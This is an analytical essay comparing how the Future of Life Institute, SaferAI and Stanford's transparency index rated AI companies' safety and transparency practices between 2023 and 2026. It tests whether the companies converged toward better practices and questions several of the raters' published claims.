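The scores of the fixed six are consistent with the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 finding of a widening gap. Their spread had risen from 0.50 to 0.68, and the distance between the two groups from 0.83 to 1.20. Most of the widening came from Zhipu AI, whose score fell by 0.49 points. Without Zhipu AI, the spread rose only from 0.54 to 0.58 and the distance from 0.97 to 1.02. Zhipu AI's score returned to its old level one edition later, so the evidence for a widening gap was weak when the institute announced it.

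The press release for the next edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), repeated the finding in stronger terms, describing "a clear and growing divide" between the top three companies and the "stragglers". By the institute's own scores, however, the divide narrowed between July and December 2025. Among the seven companies scored both times, the spread fell from 0.75 to 0.64, and the top three's lead over the other four shrank from 1.35 to 1.25 points.

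The Future of Life Institute had announced that the gap was widening when it was narrowing, but it was more careful in the full December report. There it described the gap as substantial and thought that Meta's new framework and other recent steps could help close it in the next edition. Instead, the top three companies' lead over the other five grew from 1.28 points to 1.48.

### What new companies do to the average

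The six companies graded in both 2024 and 2026 gained an average of 0.38 points. The average for all rated companies barely changed, from 1.25 to 1.27, because the 2026 edition also included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which scored 0.47, 0.87 and 0.33.

The same effect exaggerates the decline in 2026. The all-company average fell by 0.28 points, from 1.56 to 1.27. The eight companies scored in both editions averaged 1.39 in July 2026, so their decline accounts for 0.16 points of the drop and Mistral's arrival for the other 0.12.

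Mistral disputes that its score fairly measures safety. It told Axios that the index penalises companies with open-weight models, which customers can run themselves and fit with their own safety controls. The objection has some merit, because the index gives credit for protections that stop customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a company that publishes its weights can hardly enforce them. But Mistral also had no published safety framework, which a company can write even if it releases its weights.

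### Which practices improved

The July 2026 edition gives no numerical scores for domains, so domain comparisons have to use letter grades. In safety frameworks, for example, the fixed set of six companies received one D+, two D− grades and three Fs in December 2024, which average (1.3 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 0.45. In July 2026 they received B−, C+, C, C−, D and D−, which average 10.4 / 6 = 1.73.

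Letter grades round scores down, by as much as almost 0.7 points for an F. Averages calculated from letters are therefore too low, by 0.12 to 0.20 points overall depending on the edition. The noise is also larger in a single domain, where an average has to change by about 0.35 points to exceed it under the earlier assumptions.

| Domain | Average, Dec 2024 | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jul 2026 | Spread, Dec 2024 | Spread, Jul 2026 |
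|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.48 | 1.17 | 1.93 | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Current harms | 1.60 | 1.93 | 1.38 | 1.52 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Safety frameworks | 0.45 | 1.32 | 1.70 | 1.73 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Existential safety | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.10 | 1.68 | 1.62 | 1.33 | 0.70 | 1.07 |
| Information sharing | 1.17 | 2.33 | 2.18 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

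The spread in grades rose in all six domains, so the widening does not come from one badly measured domain. Only the grades for safety frameworks and information sharing improved by more than the noise.

Grades for **safety frameworks** come closest to showing a race to the top. All six companies improved, and Meta gained most, going from F to C−. About two thirds of the rise in the average came with the redesign, but the average rose another 0.42 points afterwards. The spread increased because the top three gained 1.4 points on average and the others 1.1. Three companies shared an F at the start, which hid any differences between them, so the true spread may have grown less. The growing divide that Cumming described also appeared in this domain, where the top three's lead over the other four companies rose from 1.1 to 1.5 points between July and December 2025.

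The average stopped rising in 2026. Reviewers credited several companies with fuller frameworks but criticised the top three and Meta for weakening their pause commitments. The Future of Life Institute also reported that thresholds were rarely quantitative and that OpenAI's leadership could override the company's safety advisory group. Z.ai still had no framework but received a D−, with partial credit for signing safety commitments and having a dedicated safety team.

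**Risk assessment** grades rose sharply in December 2025 and then returned to exactly where they had started. Anthropic and OpenAI fell from B to C+, and Z.ai fell from D+ to F. The reviewers said the leaders had continued their established testing process, so the lower grades may partly reflect higher demands on more capable models. But the reviewers also found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its tests, and OpenAI acknowledged that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

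A human uplift trial is a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous, such as planning a biological attack. In July 2025 Anthropic was the only company that had run one on biological risks with human participants, and the institute praised it for doing so. By December reviewers noted that Anthropic's latest round of testing had no such trial. No other company in the index followed Anthropic's example, and in July 2026 the institute found no trials at any of the nine companies for the models it graded. Such trials need many participants and take time, so this pattern fits the suggestion that companies copy a practice more readily when it requires fewer resources.

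**Existential safety** grades have barely changed. Meta, xAI and Z.ai received an F in all four editions, so the top three companies account for the whole average. The best grade in 2026 was a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI both received. (The institute's summary gives the highest grade as C−, but no company in its table received one.) Reviewers found that even these companies had no explicit strategy for controlling systems smarter than people. They rated them above the rest mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers.

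Scores in the **current harms** domain fell by 0.55 points between July and December 2025. OpenAI dropped from B to C−, and Cumming attributed the lower scores largely to incidents involving ChatGPT. The institute also replaced some of the domain's tests at the same time, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

**Information sharing** improved most between the first two editions and has declined in each edition since. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the average fell from 2.33 to 2.00 and the spread from 1.03 to 0.93. Both changes are within the noise, but they are in the direction of downward convergence. In 2026, Anthropic was still the only company that published both its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and a specification of how its models should behave.

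Grades for **governance and accountability** rose and then fell most of the way back, partly because the institute moved lobbying out of this domain. Whistleblowing policies are easier to compare across editions. In July 2025 only OpenAI had published its policy in full, and the institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to do the same. A year later Anthropic had published its policy, Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed some details, and xAI had published nothing. The practice spread mostly within the top three, with Anthropic following OpenAI in this case.

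### Meta and xAI in 2026

Meta (1.10) and xAI (1.17) had nearly the same overall score in December 2025. Both had recently published safety frameworks and received a D+ for them. Seven months later, Meta's score was twice xAI's.

| Domain | Meta, Dec 2025 | Meta, Jul 2026 | xAI, Dec 2025 | xAI, Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ | D | D− |
| Current harms | D+ | D− | F | F |
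| Safety frameworks | D+ | C− | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ | D | F |
| Information sharing | D− | D+ | C | D |

Meta gained a total of 1.6 points across four domains and lost 0.6 in current harms. Averaged over all six domains, the net gain is 0.17, close to the published rise of 0.22. The reviewers praised the company's change of attitude and the threat modelling (the account of how someone could cause harm with a model) in its new framework. They also noted that its bug bounties now covered catastrophic risks.

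Reviewers criticized Meta's framework for doing too little on chemical and biological weapons, keeping its thresholds undisclosed and giving the board no power over deployment. In the current harms category, where the institute had just added an indicator for safety incidents, one reviewer cited Meta's record on children's safety and a $375 million jury finding. Reviewers also said that Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermined an otherwise reasonable whistleblowing policy.

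Meta would have risen from sixth place to fourth in 2026 even with its old score of 1.10, because only 0.07 points separated those places in December 2025 and xAI and Z.ai then both fell. The Future of Life Institute's summary of Meta's year as a climb from sixth to fourth therefore overstates the change. Meta's gain of 0.22 is also below the noise threshold, although three rises in a row are better evidence of improvement than the last one alone.

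xAI's fall is harder to dismiss. Its losses in the table add up to 2.6 points, or 0.43 after dividing by six, and the published fall was 0.52. Governance and information sharing account for 2.0 of the 2.6 points, and the missing survey answers may explain part of that. The reviewers found the company largely silent on policy, apart from Elon Musk's personal support for a Californian safety bill, and saw a gap between what Musk said about AI risk and what xAI did.

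Reviewers also criticized xAI for reasons that had little to do with the survey. xAI published no data on whether its models could automate AI research, and one reviewer said its risk assessment had "gaping holes". Its framework named thresholds, but nobody had clear authority to act when a model crossed them, so reviewers considered them effectively non-binding. They also cited reports that people had used xAI's model Grok to produce sexual images of minors on a large scale. xAI's grade for current harms was already an F, so these reports could not lower it.

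In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed some progress for every company in the fixed six except xAI. The company's score of 0.65 was lower than in the first edition, when it had not yet published a framework.

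## SaferAI's ratings of company safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are the area where the Future of Life Institute's grades came closest to showing a race to the top. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, examines the same documents in much finer detail, scoring each on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Even the best frameworks score badly, and the frontier developers' scores hardly changed between July 2025 and early 2026. The criteria are detailed enough to show how much a company could gain by copying its peers.

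### The criteria

SaferAI groups the criteria into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers whether a company addresses the known dangers, looks for unknown ones, and works out step by step how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and whether it turns that into measurable thresholds for its models' capabilities and for its safeguards.
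- Risk treatment covers security against theft of the model, protection against misuse, control of models that might act against their developers' wishes, and continued monitoring of all this.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and who audits the result.

A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary treatment. The steps between are 10, 25, 75 and 90. Firm promises earn more than discretionary ones, so "we will" beats "we may consider". SaferAI sets the weights according to how important it thinks each criterion is. If $s_{i,k}$ is the score of company $i$ on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, the overall score is

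$$S_i=\sum_{k=1}^{65} w_k\,s_{i,k}$$

(There are a few exceptions. Where a company can reach the same goal in two ways, for example by its own checks or by an outsider's, SaferAI counts the better one.)

One criterion asks how often a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic got 100%, because its policy set both a fixed time interval and an increase in computing power after which it had to test again. Naver, a South Korean internet company, got 90% for promising a test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Google DeepMind got 10% and OpenAI got 0%. The criterion makes up a quarter of a group that makes up 40% of monitoring, which is half of risk treatment, so its weight in the overall score is

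$$0.25\times0.40\times0.50\times0.25=0.0125$$

Anthropic's full marks therefore add 1.25 points to its total. OpenAI trails Anthropic by one point overall and could close that gap by adding a testing timetable to its framework, so I don't think their order is meaningful.

SaferAI publishes its reasons for every score, with quotations from the frameworks, in more than 100,000 words. Outsiders can therefore dispute a particular judgment, which is impossible with the Future of Life Institute's confidential grades. Two researchers do the first scoring, and two others check it for consistency between companies. SaferAI has a conflict of interest, which it discloses. It helped G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, and then ranked it third of twelve.

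SaferAI sets a deliberately demanding standard. Aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop the practices it looks for, and it concedes that low scores may be natural in a young field. A test of convergence depends less on how demanding the standard is than on whether it stayed the same, and it changed between the first two editions.

### Why two leaders scored lower in July 2025

SaferAI released its first ratings on 2 October 2024. Chow (2024), in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*, reported that xAI received the worst rating. At the time, SaferAI graded companies out of 5 and counted scores above 4 as strong. Every company fell far short of that. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told Chow that the ratings were meant to develop a clear standard for how companies handle risk.

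The second edition followed on 17 July 2025. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that it was based on the safety frameworks companies had published that year. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done better the previous October, and OpenAI had since overtaken Google DeepMind for second place.

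Much of this probably comes from the change in method. The first edition gave credit for anything a company had made public, including model cards and research papers, but the second counted only the framework. SaferAI narrowed the evidence for three reasons: a framework commits a company to future conduct, while a paper may describe something it did once; large companies publish more, which could inflate their scores; and model cards vary a lot in depth, even within one company.

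The narrower rule lowers the scores of companies that do more than they promise. In a 2022 paper, Anthropic described its open-ended red-teaming, in which people attacked a model without being told which dangers to look for. SaferAI could not tell whether Anthropic still did this, because Anthropic's policy doesn't commit it to the practice. In the detailed scores SaferAI later published, Anthropic has 0% on both criteria for finding unknown risks, which together are worth 5 points of the total.

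Similarly, Campos said Google DeepMind scored comparatively low despite some good safety research because its policies contained few solid commitments. Such research could raise a company's score in 2024 but not in 2025. Campos also criticised Google for releasing its Gemini 2.5 model without sharing safety information, a failure of practice that a rating of frameworks alone can't reflect.

However, some of the fall in Anthropic's score may reflect a real change. In May 2025, the company removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its stronger security measures had to withstand. A weaker commitment should lower the score under either method. Only rescoring the 2024 frameworks on the 2025 criteria would show how much of the fall this explains, so the first two editions can't be used to test whether companies improved or converged.

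### Changes since July 2025

In December 2025 SaferAI posted a study of all twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit, with scores from 8% to 35%. SaferAI revised the study in 2026, and the range became 8% to 34%. The table gives the revised scores by dimension and in total, with the July 2025 totals of the five frontier developers for comparison.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Total, July 2025 | Total, revised study, 2026 |
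|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 35 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 22 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | | 18 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | | 18 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | | 16 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | | 11 |
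| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | | 10 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | | 8 |

These two sets of scores can be compared. Both use 65 criteria, a percentage scale and only the frameworks. The five companies are the fixed six without Z.ai, which has published no framework. Their average fell from 25.6 to 24.8, and their spreads were

$$\sigma_{2025}=\sqrt{\frac{9.4^2+7.4^2+3.6^2+5.6^2+7.6^2}{5}}=7.0$$

$$\sigma_{2026}=\sqrt{\frac{9.2^2+8.2^2+3.8^2+4.8^2+8.8^2}{5}}=7.3$$

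The average fell and the spread grew, which is the opposite of upward convergence. But the changes are tiny. Only xAI and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks during SaferAI's analysis, yet Anthropic and Meta each lost a point, presumably because SaferAI judged the same text slightly differently the second time. (Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, but SaferAI had already finished its assessment, which scored the May 2025 version.) So a one-point change means nothing, and stagnation describes these months better than divergence. If xAI had stayed at 18%, the spread would have fallen slightly, to 6.9.

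xAI's two-point fall is easier to believe, because its text changed. The draft of February 2025 committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The final version of August said only that it "may" give vetted experts or government agencies fuller versions of its publications. The draft had xAI notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency, and this too became a "may". SaferAI lowered xAI's scores for outside auditing, incident procedures, sharing information and repeated testing by third parties, which together carry about 6% of the total weight.

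xAI also deleted specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Between the two versions, it released Grok 4, which scored above the deleted thresholds on tests of hacking ability. xAI didn't explain the deletion, and SaferAI doesn't claim to know the reason, but the timing shows why an outsider would want companies to explain such changes.

Google DeepMind's score stayed at 20%, even though SaferAI found several places where the version of September 2025 was weaker than the one before:

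- Two thresholds for cyberattacks, with quantitative benchmarks, became one vaguer threshold.
- The threshold for speeding up AI research had mentioned a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 rate. The new version refers to "historical rates".
- The old version named three internal councils that oversaw decisions. The new one mentions an "appropriate governance function".

Gains elsewhere may have offset these losses. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation, the risk that a model could be used to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. SaferAI's criterion for covering known risks is worth 5 points, and Google DeepMind now scores 75% on it, the same as OpenAI. A rise from 50% to 75% would have added 1.25 points. The total score can therefore stay flat while a framework covers more risks and its commitments become weaker.

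The Future of Life Institute dates SaferAI's most recent update to July 2026. SaferAI intends to keep its method fixed, so later scores should be comparable with those from July 2025 if they use the same criteria, but not with those from October 2024. The total score is a good summary of how complete a framework is, but it is unlikely to fall much when a company drops a single important promise. For example, the criterion on halting development when safeguards fall short carries 3.25% of the total weight. Anthropic scored 50% on it before its new policy removed the promise to pause unilaterally, so the most its total could lose on that criterion is 1.6 points.

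### The ceiling on copying

The race to the top works by imitation, so it matters how much there is to imitate. SaferAI took the highest score that any of the twelve companies had on each criterion and combined these into one imaginary framework:

$$C=\sum_{k=1}^{65} w_k\,\max_i s_{i,k}$$

The result, which SaferAI calls the peer ceiling, is 54% and has been fairly stable. beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quoted 53% from SaferAI's website when Anthropic scored 35%, and the first version of the twelve-framework study gave 52%.

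Doing the same calculation for smaller groups of companies shows which companies have practices that others could copy. I calculated the third and fourth figures in the table from SaferAI's published scores and weights, and rounding could shift them by a point or so.

| Framework | Score |
|---|---|
| Median of the twelve companies | 18% |
| Anthropic, the best existing framework | 34% |
| Best provisions of Anthropic and OpenAI combined | 43% |
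| Best provisions of the five frontier developers combined | 48% |
| Best provisions of all twelve companies combined | 54% |

If every company copied Anthropic's framework word for word, the median score would nearly double and the spread would drop to zero. That would be complete upward convergence, but the industry would still score only 34%. If every company adopted the best parts of all the frameworks, the current median would triple, but companies would still be 46 points short of what SaferAI expects and far below the standard of aviation or nuclear power.

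Companies have copied little from each other's frameworks, even the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has a senior officer responsible for its policy and scores 75% for it, while OpenAI scores 0%. OpenAI has a committee that advises management on risk and scores 90% for it, while Anthropic scores 10%. OpenAI's board also has a safety committee, for which OpenAI scores 90% and Anthropic 25%. Each company could gain about nine or ten points by adopting what the other already has. Imitation should be easiest for these two, since they compete directly and read each other's policies.

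Within governance, the most widespread practice is a procedure for deciding whether to develop or release a model, for which ten of the twelve companies score at least 50%. Eight companies have nothing resembling Anthropic's risk officer, and seven have no internal audit of AI risk. A company can easily describe how it will make a decision, whereas an officer or auditor with real power can obstruct a release. This is another sign that practices spread more readily when they are easy to adopt, although the scores alone can't show who copied whom.

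On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company other than the five frontier developers. G42 is the only company with a proper risk committee of managers, Amazon describes its security in the most detail, and NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills. On these criteria, the frontier developers would have to learn from companies with weaker models. SaferAI suggests that such companies may score well because they face less pressure to carry out what they write, which makes ambitious promises easier to make.

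### What no company has written

The ceiling differs a lot between dimensions.

| Dimension | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |

Governance is the area where companies could improve most by copying existing practices, probably because banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and auditors. SaferAI suggests that AI companies are failing to adopt such practices. Risk analysis may still lack established practices to copy. A complete risk tolerance would combine a probability with a severity, such as a chance below 1% of causing more than $500 million of damage in a year. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions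 of dollars in economic damage, but neither OpenAI nor any other company says what probability of severe harm would be acceptable.

The methods for estimating such probabilities are still immature. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, lists open research questions about how to model these risks quantitatively. A company that wanted to lead on risk analysis would have to do some of this research itself.

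I doubt the whole 46-point shortfall is a research problem, though. All twelve companies score 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, and such a promise requires no new science. Nine score 0% for looking for unknown kinds of risk, and the other three score no more than 10%. OpenAI's first framework had a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk, but its current one does not. Because no other company had taken up the practice, dropping it lowered the peer ceiling.

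Companies can also copy a weaker standard. Anthropic and OpenAI already had clauses allowing them to consider competitors' conduct when deciding whether their own safeguards were adequate, and Google DeepMind added one to its framework in September 2025. Such a clause may be reasonable for one company alone, because holding back achieves less if a rival releases an equally dangerous model anyway. But once several companies have one, a lapse by any of them can lower the standard for the rest. SaferAI raises this danger without claiming that it has happened.

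All of these figures are based on what companies have written, which SaferAI takes at face value. For example, it checks whether a framework contains a threshold, but not whether the threshold is low enough to catch a dangerous model before release. The scores will therefore be too low for companies with careful internal practices but thin frameworks, and too high for companies that break their promises. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card.

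## Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023 to 2025

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published its first transparency scores in October 2023, more than a year before the Future of Life Institute's first index. Its series is the only one that began before most companies had a safety framework. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in December 2025. The six companies scored in all three editions meet the definition of upward convergence over the whole period, but the average score of the four frontier developers among them fell. The Stanford team also changed how it gathered information before the second edition and rewrote most of its questions before the third, so neither the rise nor the fall is reliable evidence of a change in transparency.

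### What the index measures

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, that companies use to build other products. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) divided transparency about such models into 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 32 cover what goes into a model (data, the people who label it, computing power), 33 cover the model itself (its size, abilities, risks and safeguards), and 35 cover its distribution and use. For example, one indicator is whether the company discloses its data workers' wages, and another is whether it explains how it enforces its usage policy.

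If $z_{i,k}$ is 1 when company $i$ discloses enough to satisfy indicator $k$, and 0 otherwise, its score is

$$S_i=\sum_{k=1}^{100} z_{i,k}$$

Two researchers score every indicator separately and discuss the ones on which they differ. They agreed on 85% of indicators in the first two editions and 89% in the third. That left about 15 disputed indicators per company in 2023 and 11 in 2025. If discussion settled these no better than a coin toss would, a company's score could change by about 5 points between those editions through scoring alone:

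$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{14.8+10.6}{4}}\approx 4.9$$

A company earns a point for disclosing something, whatever the disclosure reveals. IBM satisfied an indicator on risk evaluation by publishing its model's results for seven kinds of harm, and worse results would have earned the same point. OpenAI gained its only extra point in 2024 by explaining that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate. A company that tests its models carefully but keeps the results secret earns no points for testing.

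Many indicators also have little to do with dangerous models. The two topics closest to safety in the 2025 edition, risks and model safeguards, have five indicators each, so a company could fail all ten and still score 90 out of 100. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) warned in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that transparency is not the same as responsibility and that companies can game it. Transparency is still worth measuring because outsiders can't check a company's safety work without some disclosure.

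### The scores in three editions

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest | 54 (Meta) | 85 (BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow) | 95 (IBM) |
| Lowest | 12 (Amazon) | 33 (Adept) | 14 (Midjourney and xAI) |
| Spread | 13.5 | 13.5 | 23.1 |

(The published standard deviation for 2024 is 14.0, which divides by $n-1$. The table divides by $n$ throughout. BigCode is an open research project supported by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, and the index scores the three together.)

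These averages cover different sets of companies, so the next table follows the six that appear in every edition. Google is scored as a whole company here, and AI21 Labs is an Israeli developer that sells mainly to businesses.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 | First to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | +27 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | +10 |
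| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −23 |
| Average, all six | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 | +7.2 |
| Spread, all six | 14.0 | 11.0 | 11.3 | −2.7 |
| Average, last four | 44.5 | 51.8 | 38.3 | −6.2 |
| Spread, last four | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 | −1.3 |

(One passage in the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit the published average.)

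Between 2023 and 2024, all six companies improved and the spread of their scores fell, which is upward convergence even under the strict definition. From 2023 to 2025, the average of the six also rose and the spread fell, but that result depends on AI21 Labs and Amazon, neither of which the Future of Life Institute has graded. Among the other four companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, the average and the spread both fell over the same period, which is downward convergence.

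The catch-up slope for the six companies from 2023 to 2025 is

$$\beta=\frac{-1658}{1181}=-1.4$$

A slope below −1 means that companies that started above the average tended to finish below it. Among the six, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. Both finished below companies that had once been far behind them, which a race to the top would not produce.

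### Why scores rose in 2024

For the first edition, the Stanford team searched the internet for information companies had published. For the second, it kept the same 100 indicators but asked each company to fill in a report, which could include information the company had never made public. The team then discussed the scores with companies for several weeks, during which some disclosed more.

Bommasani and colleagues found that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. Without that information, the 2024 average would have been about 44, so roughly two thirds of the 21-point rise came from companies' answers to the Stanford team's questions.

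AI21 Labs tripled its score through its report, from 25 to 75, although both editions assessed the same model, Jurassic-2. Roughly half of its points came from new information, and it published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process. OpenAI and Meta also kept the same models, GPT-4 and Llama 2, but gained only 1 and 6 points. The frontier developers could have used the report to disclose as much as AI21 Labs did, but mostly chose not to.

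Some gains didn't require companies to reveal much. Developers' share of the available points on data labour rose from 17% to 50%, largely because three developers stated that they used no outside data workers. The other eleven earned 36%.

The choice of companies and models probably raised scores too. The team contacted 19 companies and scored only the 14 that agreed to report. Inflection, one of the three lowest scorers in 2023, declined. Companies also chose which of their models the team would assess, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that a company might pick its most transparent one.

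The public still learned useful things from the new disclosures, such as how much computing power some models took to train. But if norms were spreading between companies, companies should have begun publishing such information without a rater asking for it, and most of the 2024 rise is not evidence that they did.

### Why scores fell in 2025

Stanford HAI announced the third edition in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The 17-point drop in the overall average exaggerates the decline. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only 6 points, from 55.3 to 49.2. The rest of the drop came from replacing five companies that had averaged 63 with four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) that averaged 22.

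The share of contacted companies that agreed to report also fell, from 74% for the 2024 edition to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy. To avoid leaving out important developers, the Stanford team wrote reports for six of them from public sources, with help from an AI agent that searched for evidence. These six averaged 25 points, while the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54.

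*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies that write their own reports can include unpublished information, but may also be more open to begin with. To separate these explanations for their higher scores, it looks at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as model weights or terms of use. Companies with their own reports satisfied 4.6 of the six on average, and the others satisfied 3.5. So at least part of the gap reflects how open the companies are, and the 2024 average, which covered only volunteers, was probably too high to represent the industry.

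Seven companies wrote their own reports in both years: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses. Comparing only these seven keeps the companies and the reporting method constant. Their scores are better described as diverging than as generally declining, because the average fell only from 56.0 to 54.1 while the spread doubled from 10.7 to 22.1. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while the other five lost between 2 and 29.

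#### The new indicators

Changes to the indicators greatly weaken the comparison of those seven companies. The 2025 edition also has 100 indicators, but only 9 are identical to earlier ones. Of the rest, 36 are modified, split or merged versions of old indicators, and 55 are new.

Many indicators became stricter. A company could previously satisfy one with an incomplete description of what its model can do, even one as vague as "text generation". Now it has to list the abilities it specifically optimised late in training. To show that outsiders can reproduce a test, it has to release the code and prompts. New indicators cover topics such as protection against model theft, whistleblowing, and the risk level at which a company would not release a model.

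A few indicators became easier to satisfy. Companies now have to name only their five largest data sources of each type. They can also earn a point by explaining that a supplier holds the information and naming the supplier. These looser requirements make it hard to say how much lower a company that changed nothing would have scored in 2025.

The obvious remedy is to compare companies on the 9 indicators that stayed constant. Wan and colleagues do this only in words and with examples. They don't report totals for the nine or re-score the earlier editions on the new questions. Anyone could add up the nine, because the team publishes scores for each indicator, but a nine-point scale would be too coarse to detect small changes.

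Wan and colleagues' examples do show that companies withdrew some information they had once disclosed. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the energy used in training, though its overall score remained among the highest. Wan and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate regression, so the cases can't show how common it was, but stricter questions can't explain why a company stopped answering a question it had answered before.

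### Anthropic's rise and Meta's fall

Anthropic is the only frontier developer whose score rose clearly between 2023 and 2025. It gained 15 points in the second edition, which assessed Claude 3 instead of Claude 2. Four of those points were for risks, where it satisfied 6 of 7 indicators, up from 2. It also gained two points for how it distributes its models, two for its usage policy, and two for data and computing power combined, but lost one for data labour.

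The 5 points Anthropic lost in 2025 may mean very little, because it wrote its own report in 2024 but left the first draft to the Stanford team in 2025. It still responded to the draft scores. In 2025 it satisfied only 3 of the 34 indicators on what goes into a model, and for 27 of the 100 indicators overall it said the information was proprietary. It got full marks for its policies on acceptable use and on how its models should behave. Anthropic has therefore become more open about risks and rules, but not about how it builds its models.

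The risk scores suggest that Anthropic started as a follower. In 2023, OpenAI and Meta satisfied 4 of the 7 risk indicators, and Anthropic and Google only 2. A year later, Anthropic satisfied 6, Meta 5, OpenAI 4 and Google 3. On the five new risk indicators in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI satisfied 3 each, Google and Meta 1 each, and xAI none. The 2025 indicators differ too much from the earlier ones to compare scores, but the frontier developers were still far apart that year on the topic most relevant to safety.

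By contrast, Meta led the first edition with Llama 2, whose technical report described how the company had trained the model. The same model scored 60 points in 2024. Meta published no such report for Llama 4, and its score fell to 31 in 2025. It lost 8 points on inputs, 13 on the model and 8 on its use. Meta wrote its own transparency report for the index in both 2024 and 2025, so non-participation can't explain the drop.

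Wan and colleagues identified several of the disclosures that disappeared:

- Meta no longer described the stages of training or what each was meant to achieve.
- It no longer published the instructions it gave to people who created training data.
- For Llama 2 it had listed categories of behaviour that the model should avoid, such as helping with terrorism or giving unqualified medical advice. It gave no similar list for Llama 4.
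- It had disclosed that it used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips for Llama 2. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, but not the number of chips.

Meta also satisfied none of the five indicators on model safeguards in 2025. It released the weights of both Llama models, but that evidently didn't commit it to explaining how it had made them safe. Wan and colleagues link such withdrawals to the field's shift from research to commerce. If they are right, a company may start out open because its researchers expect to publish, but become less open as its models gain commercial value.

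### Examples that frontier developers did not follow

The index was designed to encourage developers to imitate one another. In 2023, 82 of the 100 indicators were each satisfied by at least one company, although no company satisfied more than 54. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advised developers to draw on their competitors' practices. By 2024, the number of indicators satisfied by at least one company had risen to 96. Companies had far more to copy here than in SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks, where the best provisions of all twelve companies combined earned only a little over half of the available marks.

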